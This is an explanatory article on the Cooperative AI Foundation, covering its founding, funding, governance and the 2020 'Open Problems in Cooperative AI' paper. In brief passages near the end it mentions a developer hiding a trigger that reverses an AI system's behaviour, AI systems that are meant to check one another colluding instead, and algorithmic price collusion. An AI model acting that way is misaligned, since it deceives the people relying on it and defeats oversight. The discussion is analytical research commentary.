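# The Cooperative AI Foundation: Founding, Mission, Funding and Governance

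## What the foundation is and the records it has left

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF, pronounced "safe") is a British charity that funds research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cooperate with one another and with people. It makes grants to researchers, supports doctoral students, runs events and contests, and does some research of its own. On its website, CAIF describes its mission as supporting research meant to "improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". Its main funder is Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that, under an earlier name, promised $15 million when the foundation launched in 2021.

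A cooperation problem is a situation in which several parties could all be better off but cannot easily get there. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake. If both hold back, the stock renews itself and each crew lands 10 tonnes a year. If both fish as hard as they can, the stock shrinks and each lands 4. If only one fishes hard, it lands 14 and the other lands 2. Each crew therefore catches more by fishing hard, whatever the other does (14 against 10, or 4 against 2), so two sensible crews end up with 4 tonnes each when they could have had 10. A quota would fix this if somebody set it up and both crews trusted it. Other cooperation problems involve hardly any conflict. For example, two drivers who meet in a narrow lane both want to get past, but neither knows which side the other will choose.

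CAIF's founders thought many of the world's largest problems are of this kind. The charity's profile on a nonprofit directory, Idealist's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, names climate change, nuclear war and pandemic preparedness, and adds that AI could help solve such problems or make them worse. Some of the research CAIF funds is quite close to the fishing example. Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington has a grant to study how self-interested AI agents develop cooperative norms and what part communication plays. His project includes work on simulations in which language models have to manage a common resource.

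### What it does and how large it is

Grants are the oldest part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's work. The awards listed on its website range from £10,000, for a project at University College London on agents that steer how their opponents learn, to $500,000, for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University on the game theory of cooperating machines. A later list, from July 2025, is more varied (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). It includes projects at Uppsala University on measuring how well AI systems can coerce others and at Harvard on helping negotiators in humanitarian crises.

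The charity's annual filing, *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, records that CAIF received just over 350 grant applications that year and funded three, for £657,000 in total. Two more were awaiting revision. The trustees were evidently dissatisfied with so low a rate. For 2025 they planned a more specific call and a two-stage process, hoping to fund more proposals and take up less of applicants' time.

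The same filing describes the rest of the year's programme. CAIF opened a fellowship for doctoral students, received 150 applications and chose 16 fellows, eight with full funding and eight with other benefits. It held a four-day summer school in Santa Cruz, California, for 46 early-career people, and a retreat there for 38 senior researchers. It also ran the Concordia Contest, in which participants built language-model agents and placed them in text-based worlds similar to tabletop role-playing games. The 197 participants made 878 submissions, 15 of which did better than the best baseline agent.

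Those figures count activities, and CAIF is fairly open about what they leave out. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) explained that the charity's work typically takes years to produce results and that many of the funded projects had not finished, so the report mostly covered activities and the reasons for expecting them to matter. Attendance figures and participant surveys can show that an event took place and that people liked it, but they are weak evidence that AI systems will cooperate any better.

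CAIF's own research and policy work has grown since. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* lists a report on the risks of many AI systems interacting (February 2025) and a memo on how to govern such systems (September 2026). A recruitment notice from spring 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer*, describes the charity as "a grantmaking and research organisation". In June 2026 CAIF also began to expand its grantmaking by joining with larger funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announces up to $10 million in total for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents. The announcement does not break that sum down by partner, so it does not show how much CAIF itself will spend.

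The staff is small for this much activity. The average number of employees rose from three in 2022 to five in 2023 and six in 2024, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a copy of the charity's entry in the official register. The most recent count is 11, from an undated team list on CAIF's website. The page around the list gives an application deadline of 16 November 2025, so the list is probably from that autumn. It may include contractors, whom the average excludes (the 2024 accounts show nearly £50,000 for consulting). The number has very likely changed since, because by late 2026 CAIF's homepage named a research strategist, Will Anderson, who is not among the 11.

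The whole team works remotely, and in spring 2026 its members were in the UK, Sweden, the Netherlands and France. A managing director and a research director had led the team jointly. In September, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, would take over as chief executive in October.

In 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at DeepMind, published a paper on open problems in cooperative AI. A commentary in *Nature* announced the foundation on 4 May 2021, and its founders set up a company on 30 June. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered that company as a charity on 12 December 2022. In 2025 two of the five original trustees resigned, three new ones joined, and a new chair took over.

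### Some charity law and charity accounting

CAIF is a charitable company limited by guarantee. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. They put in no capital, but promise to contribute a fixed sum, usually a token one, towards the company's debts if it closes. This promise is the guarantee, and the fixed sum is the most they can lose. Companies House's *Company Overview for Cooperative AI Foundation (13485176)*, an entry in the national register of companies, lists CAIF as a private company of this kind "without share capital", so it has no shareholders to receive a dividend. Because CAIF is charitable, it must also use its money for the charitable purposes, or objects, in its governing document.

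CAIF is subject to both company law and charity law. In 2024 it was small enough to be exempt from an audit under company law, but charity law still required one. As a result, Endole's company-data page, *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, lists the 2024 accounts under "total exemption full", a label for companies that need no audit, although the accounts include an auditor's report.

CAIF's trustees are legally responsible for the charity and are also the directors of the company. They must keep proper accounting records, safeguard the charity's assets, take reasonable steps against fraud, and approve the accounts only if satisfied that these give a true and fair view of its affairs. They are unpaid and claimed no expenses in 2024. The staff run the charity from day to day, and the website lists academic and industry researchers as advisers, but neither role makes a person a trustee.

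People use several funding terms interchangeably, though they mean different things. Suppose a funder announces £4 million for a charity, in four yearly instalments of £1 million, and keeps the right to stop paying. The £4 million is a pledge, which means it has been promised but may not arrive. Each instalment is a tranche. An endowment is capital that a funder hands over for the charity to hold and draw support from over the years, typically by investing it and spending the return. Some endowments let trustees spend the capital as well.

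Under CAIF's accounting policy, the charity records money as income in a given year only if it is entitled to the money, will probably receive it, and can measure the amount reliably. In the example, the first year's accounts would include £1 million as income, but not the other £3 million. If the funder sent the second instalment early, in December, the charity's bank balance would rise by £1 million but its income would not. The charity would record the sum as deferred income, a liability, until it became entitled to the money. A pledge, a bank balance and a year's income can therefore differ without any of the figures being wrong.

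CAIF's publicity has used "commitment" and "endowment" loosely from early on. The website mentions a $15 million "commitment" and, further down the same page, a "philanthropic endowment". The Idealist profile has "initial endowment". EA Forum's community wiki entry, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, uses both "grant" and "endowment". The financial record is strong evidence of a pledge. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* lists £0 in endowment income for every reported period from 2022 to 2024. At the end of 2024 the charity held its reserves in cash and had no interest-bearing account. The trustees' report for that year describes $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures as the 2024 tranche of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million.

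### What each kind of record can establish

The founders' papers are the best evidence of intentions because they record, in the researchers' own words and at a known date, what the group hoped a new field would achieve. But the papers came before the charity and do not bind it, and researchers who want to start a field have good reason to present it as urgent. CAIF no longer treats the early ideas as fixed. In its 2026 advertisement for a chief executive, it warned that "our foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means may need to evolve".

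Announcements show what somebody promised in public and when, and their exact wording matters. The 2021 launch page described the Cooperative AI Foundation as a "forthcoming" charity with a "prospective" board and an "initial" commitment of money. A later version of the page described it as a "new" charity and dropped the word "prospective". Neither version is evidence that any money had moved. The promise about the board can be checked, and it was kept. The five prospective trustees of 2021 were the five who served throughout 2024.

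Undated web pages are harder to use. About four years after the launch, CAIF's page about itself still called the charity "new" and had placeholder Latin text under the heading for grants. The page is a fair source for how CAIF describes its purpose, but it is not reliable for establishing who held which post in a given month.

The audited accounts are by far the strongest source on money received and spent, because an outside firm has tested them. The auditors of the 2024 accounts, Griffin of Exeter, offered "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee, that the accounts contained no error or fraud large enough to sway a reader's decisions. Their opinion covered the financial statements and notes. They read the trustees' narrative at the front of the same document only for inconsistencies.

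That boundary makes the pledge harder to trace. The audited notes for 2024 give grants received as a single line, £2,360,012, without naming a funder. The name Macroscopic Ventures, the $3.0 million and the $11.4 million all appear in the narrative. The £2,360,012 roughly matches the $3.0 million at that year's exchange rates, and there is no particular reason to doubt the trustees. But the trustees' statement is the only evidence linking the income to the funder, and the auditors did not certify that link.

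The two public registers record who was legally responsible and from what date. The Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation* gives the date of registration, and Companies House's *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation (13485176)* dates the incorporation, the change of name and the new articles of December 2022. Other fields in the registers are less reliable. The charity register gives CAIF's area of operation as England and Wales, though many of its grants go to American universities. The address on both registers is its auditors' office.

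The charity register's financial figures omit the foundation's first year, so they also need to be read alongside the company filings. CAIF moved the end of its accounting year from June to December, so the register's row for 2022 covers only the second half of that year. The charity's own list of grants begins in 2021.

CAIF's website and the public registers sometimes contradict each other. The website lists six trustees, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Endole still listed Horvitz as a director in November 2025, but OpenCharities' copy of the charity register lists five trustees, not including him. That copy is undated, but it includes a trustee who joined in October 2025. Most likely Horvitz has left and nobody has updated the website. The register is the better guide to who is legally responsible for the charity.

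None of these records cover private dealings. Companies House publishes the date a director resigned but not the reason, and the accounts list the sums the trustees approved without the discussion behind them. A charity does not have to publish its minutes and letters, where one would expect to find how the funder arrived at $15 million, who else the founders approached for money or for the board, and why two trustees stepped down within about three months of each other in 2025.

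## The 2020 paper on open problems in cooperative AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation grew out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a new field of research and set out questions for it over more than thirty pages.

Eight people wrote the paper, and seven of them list DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as an affiliation: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin R. McKee, Joel Z. Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. Larson also lists the University of Waterloo in Canada. The first author, Allan Dafoe, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. GovAI's publications page lists the paper as a "DeepMind Report". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe recalled that he was informally advising Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief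 executive, around the time he left GovAI to work at DeepMind.

The title page gives August 2019 for the first draft and 15 December 2020 for the version now online. The authors prepared the later version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. From June 2020, some of them had already sent possible co-organisers a short statement of the same programme, which went online on 1 September. The ideas in the first draft were at least 20 months old when the foundation launched. The abstract ends with a web address for continuing the conversation, which is now the address of CAIF's website. According to GovAI's summary page, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation".

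### The case for a separate field

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" opens by arguing that most AI research had tried to make individual agents and algorithms more intelligent. It calls for more work on social intelligence, meaning the ability of groups to cooperate well enough to solve the problems they face. The most celebrated results with several agents had come from chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent that learns only from such games never has an opportunity to cooperate.

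Researchers had good technical reasons for choosing those games. In a two-player game of pure conflict, the strategy that best protects a player against the worst an opponent can do is also an equilibrium strategy, so neither player can gain by departing from it alone. A computer can find such a strategy efficiently, and it guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. Many of these advantages disappear when the players' interests partly overlap.

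To check their impression of the literature, Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted how often different fields cited each kind. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (which trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes) gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. The count shows a real tilt towards conflict, but not that machine learning was ignoring cooperation, because the keywords are a rough proxy, as they acknowledged, and most of the field's multi-agent citations went to other work.

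They also used a standard catalogue of games in which two players each choose between two actions. If each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. This count is a poor guide to how often each kind of game occurs in real life, and on that question the authors could offer only their belief that pure conflict is rare.

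The authors also thought that, other things being equal, it was better to start research on cooperative AI early. Much cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, rules and precedents, which are hard to change once everyone has adapted to them. If companies deploy large numbers of AI systems before anyone has thought about how the systems should deal with one another, poor conventions could persist.

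"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" called for the field to have a "technically precise, problem-defined scope", because its authors feared that the name would otherwise come to cover anything trustworthy or beneficial. The paper defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This definition takes the individuals' preferences as given, which distinguishes the field from alignment, the effort to make an AI system want what the people in charge of it intend. The paper described alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a person and a machine that ought to serve that person, and cooperative AI as mainly about "horizontal" problems, between two or more parties whose wishes all count.

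The paper's scope is enormous. It covers machine translation, auctions, voting rules, cryptography, brain–computer interfaces and the design of social media, and most of these already had their own researchers. The authors describe cooperative AI as "an independent bet" and not an umbrella term. They see a research field as a guess about which people would benefit from talking to one another. Calling biology applied chemistry, for instance, tells us little, and biologists still benefit from having their own field. They thought the existing areas lacked a common goal to connect their separate work, a common theory and vocabulary, and regular contact with other sciences that study cooperation. Such a bet is hard to test before seeing whether the conversations take place and produce anything.

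"Cooperative AI" probably has no single precise meaning. *Cooperative AI*, a later EA Forum post about what had confused a newcomer to the subject, lists differing definitions collected during preparation for a job interview. At least five of them come word for word from the 2020 paper. One is the definition about joint welfare, another covers any AI research that can help solve problems of cooperation, and others describe particular goals, such as building machines with the necessary abilities.

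### Interests, agents and points of view

The paper sorts opportunities for cooperation along several dimensions, starting with how far the parties' interests coincide. Interests may coincide completely, as when two delivery vans from the same firm want to travel in convoy, or be wholly opposed, which makes cooperation impossible. Most situations fall between these extremes, and game theorists call them mixed-motive. For example, two drivers competing for the last parking space both want to avoid a collision. Trust, deception and broken promises matter mainly in mixed-motive situations, and the authors wanted far more research on them.

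Cooperation problems also differ in whether the parties are people, machines, organisations or a mixture, and results for one group may not carry over to another. Machines can exchange more information than people and react faster, but they may also settle on solutions that no human group would reach, or on a private language that people cannot follow. Mixed groups have their own problems. For example, self-driving cars that worked well with other automated cars have struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only edged forward at a junction.

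Researchers can also choose whose welfare to work for. Those who take the individual's point of view try to make one agent better at getting what it wants alongside others, as a car maker does when it wants its cars to merge smoothly. This usually means improving the agent's strategy against others who respond to it. Those who take the planner's point of view try to make a whole population better off, usually by changing rules or incentives, as a city does when it sets road charges. They have to work out where the strategies of thousands of agents will settle, a question that somewhat resembles problems in statistical physics.

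### Four capabilities on the road

Most of the paper is about four capabilities that cooperation may need: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Traffic is the running example, since drivers routinely have to cooperate with strangers.

In the paper's broad sense, an agent has understanding if its behaviour takes proper account of the consequences of its actions, what others will do, or the beliefs and preferences behind what others do. A self-driving car needs to know which side of the road people use, and to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it and whether the driver beside it is trying to cross several lanes in a hurry. Understanding does not require conscious thought, so a strategy that training or evolution has fitted to other people's habits also counts.

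Understanding each other better usually helps players cooperate, but it can also undermine cooperation. Suppose two players know that they will meet exactly ten times, and that in each round either can gain by cheating the other. In the tenth round, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. If both foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It works only if each player knows that the other knows, and so on, about ten levels deep. Players who understand each other less deeply can keep cooperating for longer.

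Communication is the explicit sharing of information. A self-driving car, for example, may need to recognize that a police officer's wave means "go through", let the cars behind know that it is waiting for someone to pull out of a space, or warn them quickly of debris on the road. The parties need some common ground, so that a signal means the same thing to both, and a channel with enough speed and bandwidth. Delay can matter a great deal. A radio message to a rover on Mars takes between 3 and 23 minutes, so engineers send general instructions and leave the steering to the rover.

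The paper includes a game, the Stag Hunt, in which talking is enough to get the players to cooperate. Two hunters score 1 each if both go after the stag. A hunter who settles for a hare scores 0, and one who goes after the stag alone scores −1.2. If you think your partner is equally likely to choose either, hunting the stag earns you −0.1 on average, so you take the hare, and so does your partner. If you can say "stag" and be understood, your partner's best reply is to hunt the stag, and you then do best by hunting it too. Talking may not be enough in the game of Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. If one announces that they will drive straight on, the other may pretend not to have heard.

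Commitment, the ability to bind oneself credibly to a future action, can help when communication is not enough. The driver of car B may be willing to let car A into the lane, but only if A will keep moving across it. A driver waiting for a parking space might let other cars pass if their drivers could credibly promise not to take it. Some commitments are unconditional, like that of a driver in a game of Chicken who removes the steering wheel. Others depend on what somebody else does, and these are harder to arrange and often more useful. Several American states, for example, have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states agree to do the same.

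People make promises credible by staking their reputation on them, signing a contract, or handing the decision to a third party both sides trust. The authors thought machines might have other ways to do this. Tamper-proof hardware could record what a car's sensors detected before an accident, and a program could carry out an agreement once its conditions were met.

Institutions are the rules, norms and shared expectations that shape how people deal with one another. Driving on the left is a very simple institution that nobody needs to enforce, because nobody gains by breaking it. A congestion charge is a more formal one. The authors asked whether AI could help set such a charge at the level best for human welfare. They also asked whether a navigation app could steer a population of drivers onto routes that leave some better off and none worse off, while still giving each driver a reason to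 follow its advice.

The four categories overlap. A contract is a way to make a commitment, but it is of little use without courts, which are institutions. Dafoe and colleagues also discuss reputation under both headings. The categories are best read as a list of places where cooperation can break down.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a fine

Commitment is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma because both players already know everything relevant. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they score 3 each, and if both defect, they score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. Now suppose somebody can fine each defector 3 points. One player's scores are then as follows.

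| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, with no fine | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, with a fine of 3 | 2 | −2 |

Without the fine, the players are in the same position as the two fishing crews, so both defect and get 1. With the fine, cooperating is better whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 0 against −2), so both cooperate and get 3, and neither has to pay the fine. Any fine above 2 would be enough, because a player can gain at most 2 by defecting. The crews can gain up to 4 tonnes by fishing hard, so their fine would have to be worth more than 4 tonnes. The paper's version of the dilemma has smaller stakes, and a fine of just over 0.5 would be enough.

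A conditional promise can achieve the same result without a fine. If you bind yourself to cooperate exactly when I do, I get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so I cooperate. An unconditional promise would be a mistake, because I would then defect and take the 5.

Repetition may also be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose there is an even chance of another round after each one, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. The game lasts two rounds on average, so steady cooperation yields 6. Defecting immediately yields 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there is one on average, so the total is also 6. If the chance of another round is higher, steady cooperation yields more.

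Each of these solutions requires that someone can identify defectors and collect the fine, that promises are binding, or that the players expect to meet again. Two AI systems that trade once, for owners in different countries, may meet none of these conditions. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" therefore treats the design of commitments and institutions as open research problems, even though the textbook answer to the dilemma is old.

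### How cooperation can do harm

Dafoe and colleagues gave a section of the paper to the ways that promoting cooperation can cause harm. A fine that enforces cooperation works by threatening people, and the same fine could hold a price-fixing ring together. If the two players are firms and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, the firms do better, but their customers, who do not appear in the table, pay more.

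Some of the harm from cooperation falls on outsiders. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on hidden marketplaces help criminals trust one another. Bidders in an auction can agree to keep their offers low. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" cites work by economists and lawyers suggesting that pricing algorithms could make collusion between firms more likely, even if the firms never communicate. Competition often benefits outsiders, which is why the law forbids some kinds of cooperation and examiners forbid students to share answers.

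A different danger is that the skills of cooperation are also useful for coercion. Somebody who understands what you want probably also understands what you fear. An agent that learns to recognise honest messages in a mixed-motive setting will learn something about how to fake them. Any device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too.

Researchers also cannot simply remove the coercive part. Contracts work because the parties accept punishment for breaking them, and many groups maintain cooperation by punishing members who take advantage. Rivalry between groups has also been one of the main reasons people learned to cooperate within them. Training AI agents through similar rivalry might well produce good teammates that are also skilled at fighting outsiders.

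In response, the authors hypothesized that large, widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make the world better off overall. They argued that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that if nearly everyone gets better at cooperating, the benefits should often outweigh the harm to those left out. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard keep the same chance of winning, whereas improvements in cooperation add up. They also appealed to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to modern states, have tended to prevail over smaller and more parasitic ones.

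These arguments are plausible but not very strong. The hypothesis covers gains that are large and widely shared, but a new technology often reaches a few firms or governments first. On deterrence, the authors noted that nuclear weapons had not led to more destruction, but a few decades without a nuclear war is little evidence about an event that might be rare and would be catastrophic. The historical pattern partly reflects who survived, and large states have sometimes mistreated the people they absorbed.

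The authors went on to ask which abilities favour cooperation over coercion, so they seem to have known that the hypothesis would not settle the matter. They suggested a channel for cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, because an agent that gains nothing from listening can ignore it. They also suggested hardware that can verify what a machine has observed, and commitments that need every party's consent. CAIF later had to turn the authors' question into a funding policy.

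### Reception and later use

People working on AI alignment were already arguing about the same questions when the paper appeared. In May 2020, Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and David Krueger published ARCHES, an agenda that relates 29 directions in AI research to existential risk, according to CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020). Dafoe and colleagues cited it in a footnote as partly concerned with cooperation, along with a similarly motivated paper from November 2020 that was mostly about cooperation between people and machines.

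A month before the paper came out, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated the value of existing research areas for preventing catastrophes that threaten humanity as a whole. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and 6 out of 10 for educational value, scores he described as entirely subjective, and expected it to be no longer neglected at all by 2030. He allowed that the research might produce cooperative agents, but worried that it would mainly help companies release fleets of agents that interact with one another and not with people, which could be dangerous in itself. The helpfulness score applies to only part of cooperative AI. The open problems paper's authors had a background in reinforcement learning and expected much from it, but their field also covered voting, contracts and tools for people.

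The discussion under Critch's post came closer to questioning whether cooperative AI was a distinct field. A fellow alignment researcher argued that AI systems that did roughly what their owners wanted would face much the same coordination problems as people do, so it would generally be more valuable to study and improve existing human institutions than to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. The same commenter doubted that cooperation was special compared with other ways of making people or institutions more capable, since it helps people solve problems but also speeds up the human activity that creates new ones. Weighing these two effects, the commenter ranked better cooperation above bigger brains and below more accurate beliefs.

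Critch agreed in part, but he thought the problem was different in kind for AI systems and that his critic undervalued technical work that could also help people. His example was blockchain technology, whose smart contracts let strangers make agreements that are open to inspection and execute automatically. The example is a fair reply to the claim that technical research has little to offer human institutions, but it is weaker evidence that researchers needed a new field to do the work.

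The EA Forum post *Cooperative AI* argues that alignment alone would not solve the problem. If two groups each have an AI system that faithfully serves them, the two systems can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma and leave both groups worse off than necessary. A later comment by the same writer put more weight on settings with mixed motives and treated the case of one person with one AI system as less central. That narrower description is easier to defend than the full scope of the paper. It identifies a problem that alignment leaves open, though people could still work on it under the older name of multi-agent research.

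Another alignment researcher responded more warmly in 2021, writing about a shorter commentary in *Nature* by some of the same authors. The reviewer thought that success would reduce existential risk because AI systems would be less likely to fall into conflicts or failed bargains, an AI system that was good at cooperating with people should be easier to align, and people might handle pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change better. The reviewer was most hopeful about helping people to cooperate and less sure about the proposed methods, and suggested that fine-tuning a large language model on human judgements of what is cooperative might work better. These early commentators were not complete outsiders, since the 2020 paper's acknowledgements thank several alignment researchers, including Critch.

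The paper's suggestion about language models was a good guess at where research would go. Its framework has also lasted. Lecture slides from 2025 at the University of Waterloo, Larson's university, still gave its definition of the field, its four capabilities and its example of self-driving cars. The 2020 paper anticipated special training environments in which agents would learn to cooperate, whereas newer work often tests how existing language models treat one another. In September 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) hosted a seminar by Zhijing Jin on whether language-model agents cooperate, which drew on two simulations, GovSim and SanctSim. CAIF's introductory course, *What is Cooperative AI?*, asks students for research questions on the safety of many language models interacting. A talk listed in CAIF's *Updates in Cooperative AI* argued for improving agents' dispositions as well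 as their capacities, since an agent may be able to cooperate but not be inclined to. The 2020 paper had raised dispositions only briefly, in asking how to test AI agents for a tendency to coerce. By June 2026 CAIF and its larger partners were offering funding for research on whole populations of agents. Much of this work examines how such agents behave, and it is too early to say that the agenda has made them cooperate better. As late as 2025, developers were still building and testing most AI systems in isolation, which is close to the paper's opening complaint.

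## From the paper to the launch announcement of May 2021

Dafoe and colleagues put their paper online on 15 December 2020, and the foundation was announced twenty weeks later, on 4 May 2021. The public steps in between are well documented, but very few records show what happened in private, such as who first suggested a foundation.

### The workshop

The NeurIPS workshop for which the paper was written took place online on 12 December 2020. The conference's page for it, *Cooperative AI*, lists nine organisers. Dafoe, Graepel, Larson and Bachrach had co-written the paper. The other five were Dario Amodei, who was about to lead a new AI company, Anthropic; Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University; Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Four of the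 nine later became trustees of the foundation, and Conitzer received its first large grant.

The organisers wanted scholars from different backgrounds to discuss what AI research could contribute to the study of cooperation. According to the schedule, which the Cooperative AI Foundation still hosts, the speakers included James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who works on international conflict. Hadfield spoke about the norms that cooperation depends on, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin spoke about machines that have to work as a team without coordinating beforehand. The accepted papers covered bidding in bridge, the board game Diplomacy and voting in the Israeli parliament. The organisers had also asked for research on exclusion, collusion and coercion, and one team contributed faster algorithms for players who collude against an opponent.

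Much of this work would probably have been done without the new label, since several papers addressed general questions such as how to compare reward functions. The workshop is better evidence that researchers from established areas would attend an event on "cooperative AI" than that the label had led to new research.

DeepMind, the Partnership on AI and the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British machine-learning charity, sponsored the workshop. The Cooperative AI Foundation's future funder was not a sponsor. *Workshop* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), the organizers' entry in the conference schedule, lists the web address that the Cooperative AI Foundation later took over. Most of the foundation's board also came from the workshop.

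### The commentary in Nature

On 4 May 2021 *Nature* published "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", a four-page commentary by Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel. All six had organised the workshop, and Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz were prospective trustees of the foundation announced in the commentary.

The commentary addressed scientists in general and put more weight on urgency than the paper had. *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a summary from Larson's department at Waterloo, the Cheriton School of Computer Science, outlines its argument. AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people every day while understanding very little about them. Systems that interact quickly with each other and with people would soon be common on roads, in financial markets and in security. If they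 handled people badly, they could damage personal and social relationships and fail to deliver what their makers promised.

The authors divided the subject by who is cooperating with whom, which is a good deal simpler than the paper's several dimensions. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, set out the three kinds in the Alignment Newsletter:

- In AI–AI cooperation, machines have to work with other machines. Shah's examples were Diplomacy and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.
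- In AI–human cooperation, a machine has to understand and work with a person, for instance by working out what that person wants while helping. With several people involved, it also needs to understand their norms and institutions.
- In human–human cooperation, AI is a tool that helps people deal with one another, as machine translation does for people with no common language.

Shah thought the first two were almost special cases of the third, because an AI system that bargains well is usually bargaining on someone's behalf. This argument is persuasive when the system has a clear owner, but less so when dealings between AI systems affect people whom none of them represents.

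The commentary also predicted that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. This matters a great deal to the case for a foundation, because otherwise a charity would be paying for something that AI companies were going to produce anyway. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described the opposing view, which he called the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", that AGI systems will be so good at cooperating that they can solve the world's coordination problems themselves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most tasks.) Dafoe named Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman as researchers who agree that cooperation between such systems is very important but expect it to arrive with general progress in AI.

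Machines have some obvious advantages. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that they can exchange far more words than people have patience for, and that an owner can run copies of a model to show how it will respond to an offer. Dafoe replied that people have advantages too, because they share a biology, can often read each other's faces, and want a fairly narrow range of things. Most people would not stake a whole company on a coin toss that would double its value or wipe it out, but an AI system might. Letting the other side inspect the system may not be enough, because its developer could have hidden a trigger that reverses its behaviour. These are decent reasons for doubt, but they don't establish how the systems will turn out, and Dafoe wanted more measurement of how well current models cooperate.

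Other critics worry about what would happen if the programme succeeded. Some safety researchers would prefer AI systems to become superhuman at something like materials science while remaining socially naive, because they would be easier to manage. Dafoe also thought that one of the biggest risks of his programme was collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. He still favoured pursuing it because he considers global coordination so important.

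Waterloo's summary, published two days after the commentary, covers the science but does not mention the foundation or the funding. Shah described the foundation as a new nonprofit that "supports research on these topics", though in May 2021 it was still planning to do so.

### The launch page and its promises

The Cooperative AI Foundation's archived launch page lists Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly as prospective board members. All except Donnelly had organised the workshop. In a three-sentence statement below the names, the funder, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), confirmed the $15 million, gave its own concern as the quality of life of future generations, and endorsed the foundation's mission. The statement included no timetable for the money and mentioned no conditions.

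The funder wrote "we have committed" eight weeks before the founders set up the company, so the company could not yet receive a payment on launch day.

For details of its plans the launch page referred readers to a list of activities. The surviving copy from the Cooperative AI Foundation is undated and may be somewhat later than the launch, since it already advertises a first seminar series. The foundation intended to:

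- make grants for research, especially work that was important, tractable and neglected, including test environments and ways of measuring cooperation;
- offer scholarships to promising young researchers;
- continue the workshops at major AI conferences;
- host online seminars on new directions in the field;
- consider prizes and tournaments.

None of these promises included an amount or a date, and some took years to fulfil. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for the tournament, which was run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes. It tested whether agents could cooperate with partners they had not met before, in situations that called for bargaining or for enforcing agreements. A fellowship scheme for doctoral students followed in 2024.

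### How far the paper led to the foundation

GovAI makes the strongest claim for the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, writing in its web summary that the paper "resulted in" the foundation. In the summary's next paragraph, GovAI more modestly describes the foundation's work as "inspired by the paper". It repeated the stronger claim in its annual report for 2021.

GovAI was close to these events but hardly neutral. Dafoe had founded it and was still its president, and it had reason to claim a large achievement in its report on the year. In the same report, GovAI thanked CERR for funding it. GovAI may therefore have known CERR's reasons for funding the foundation, but it did not give any.

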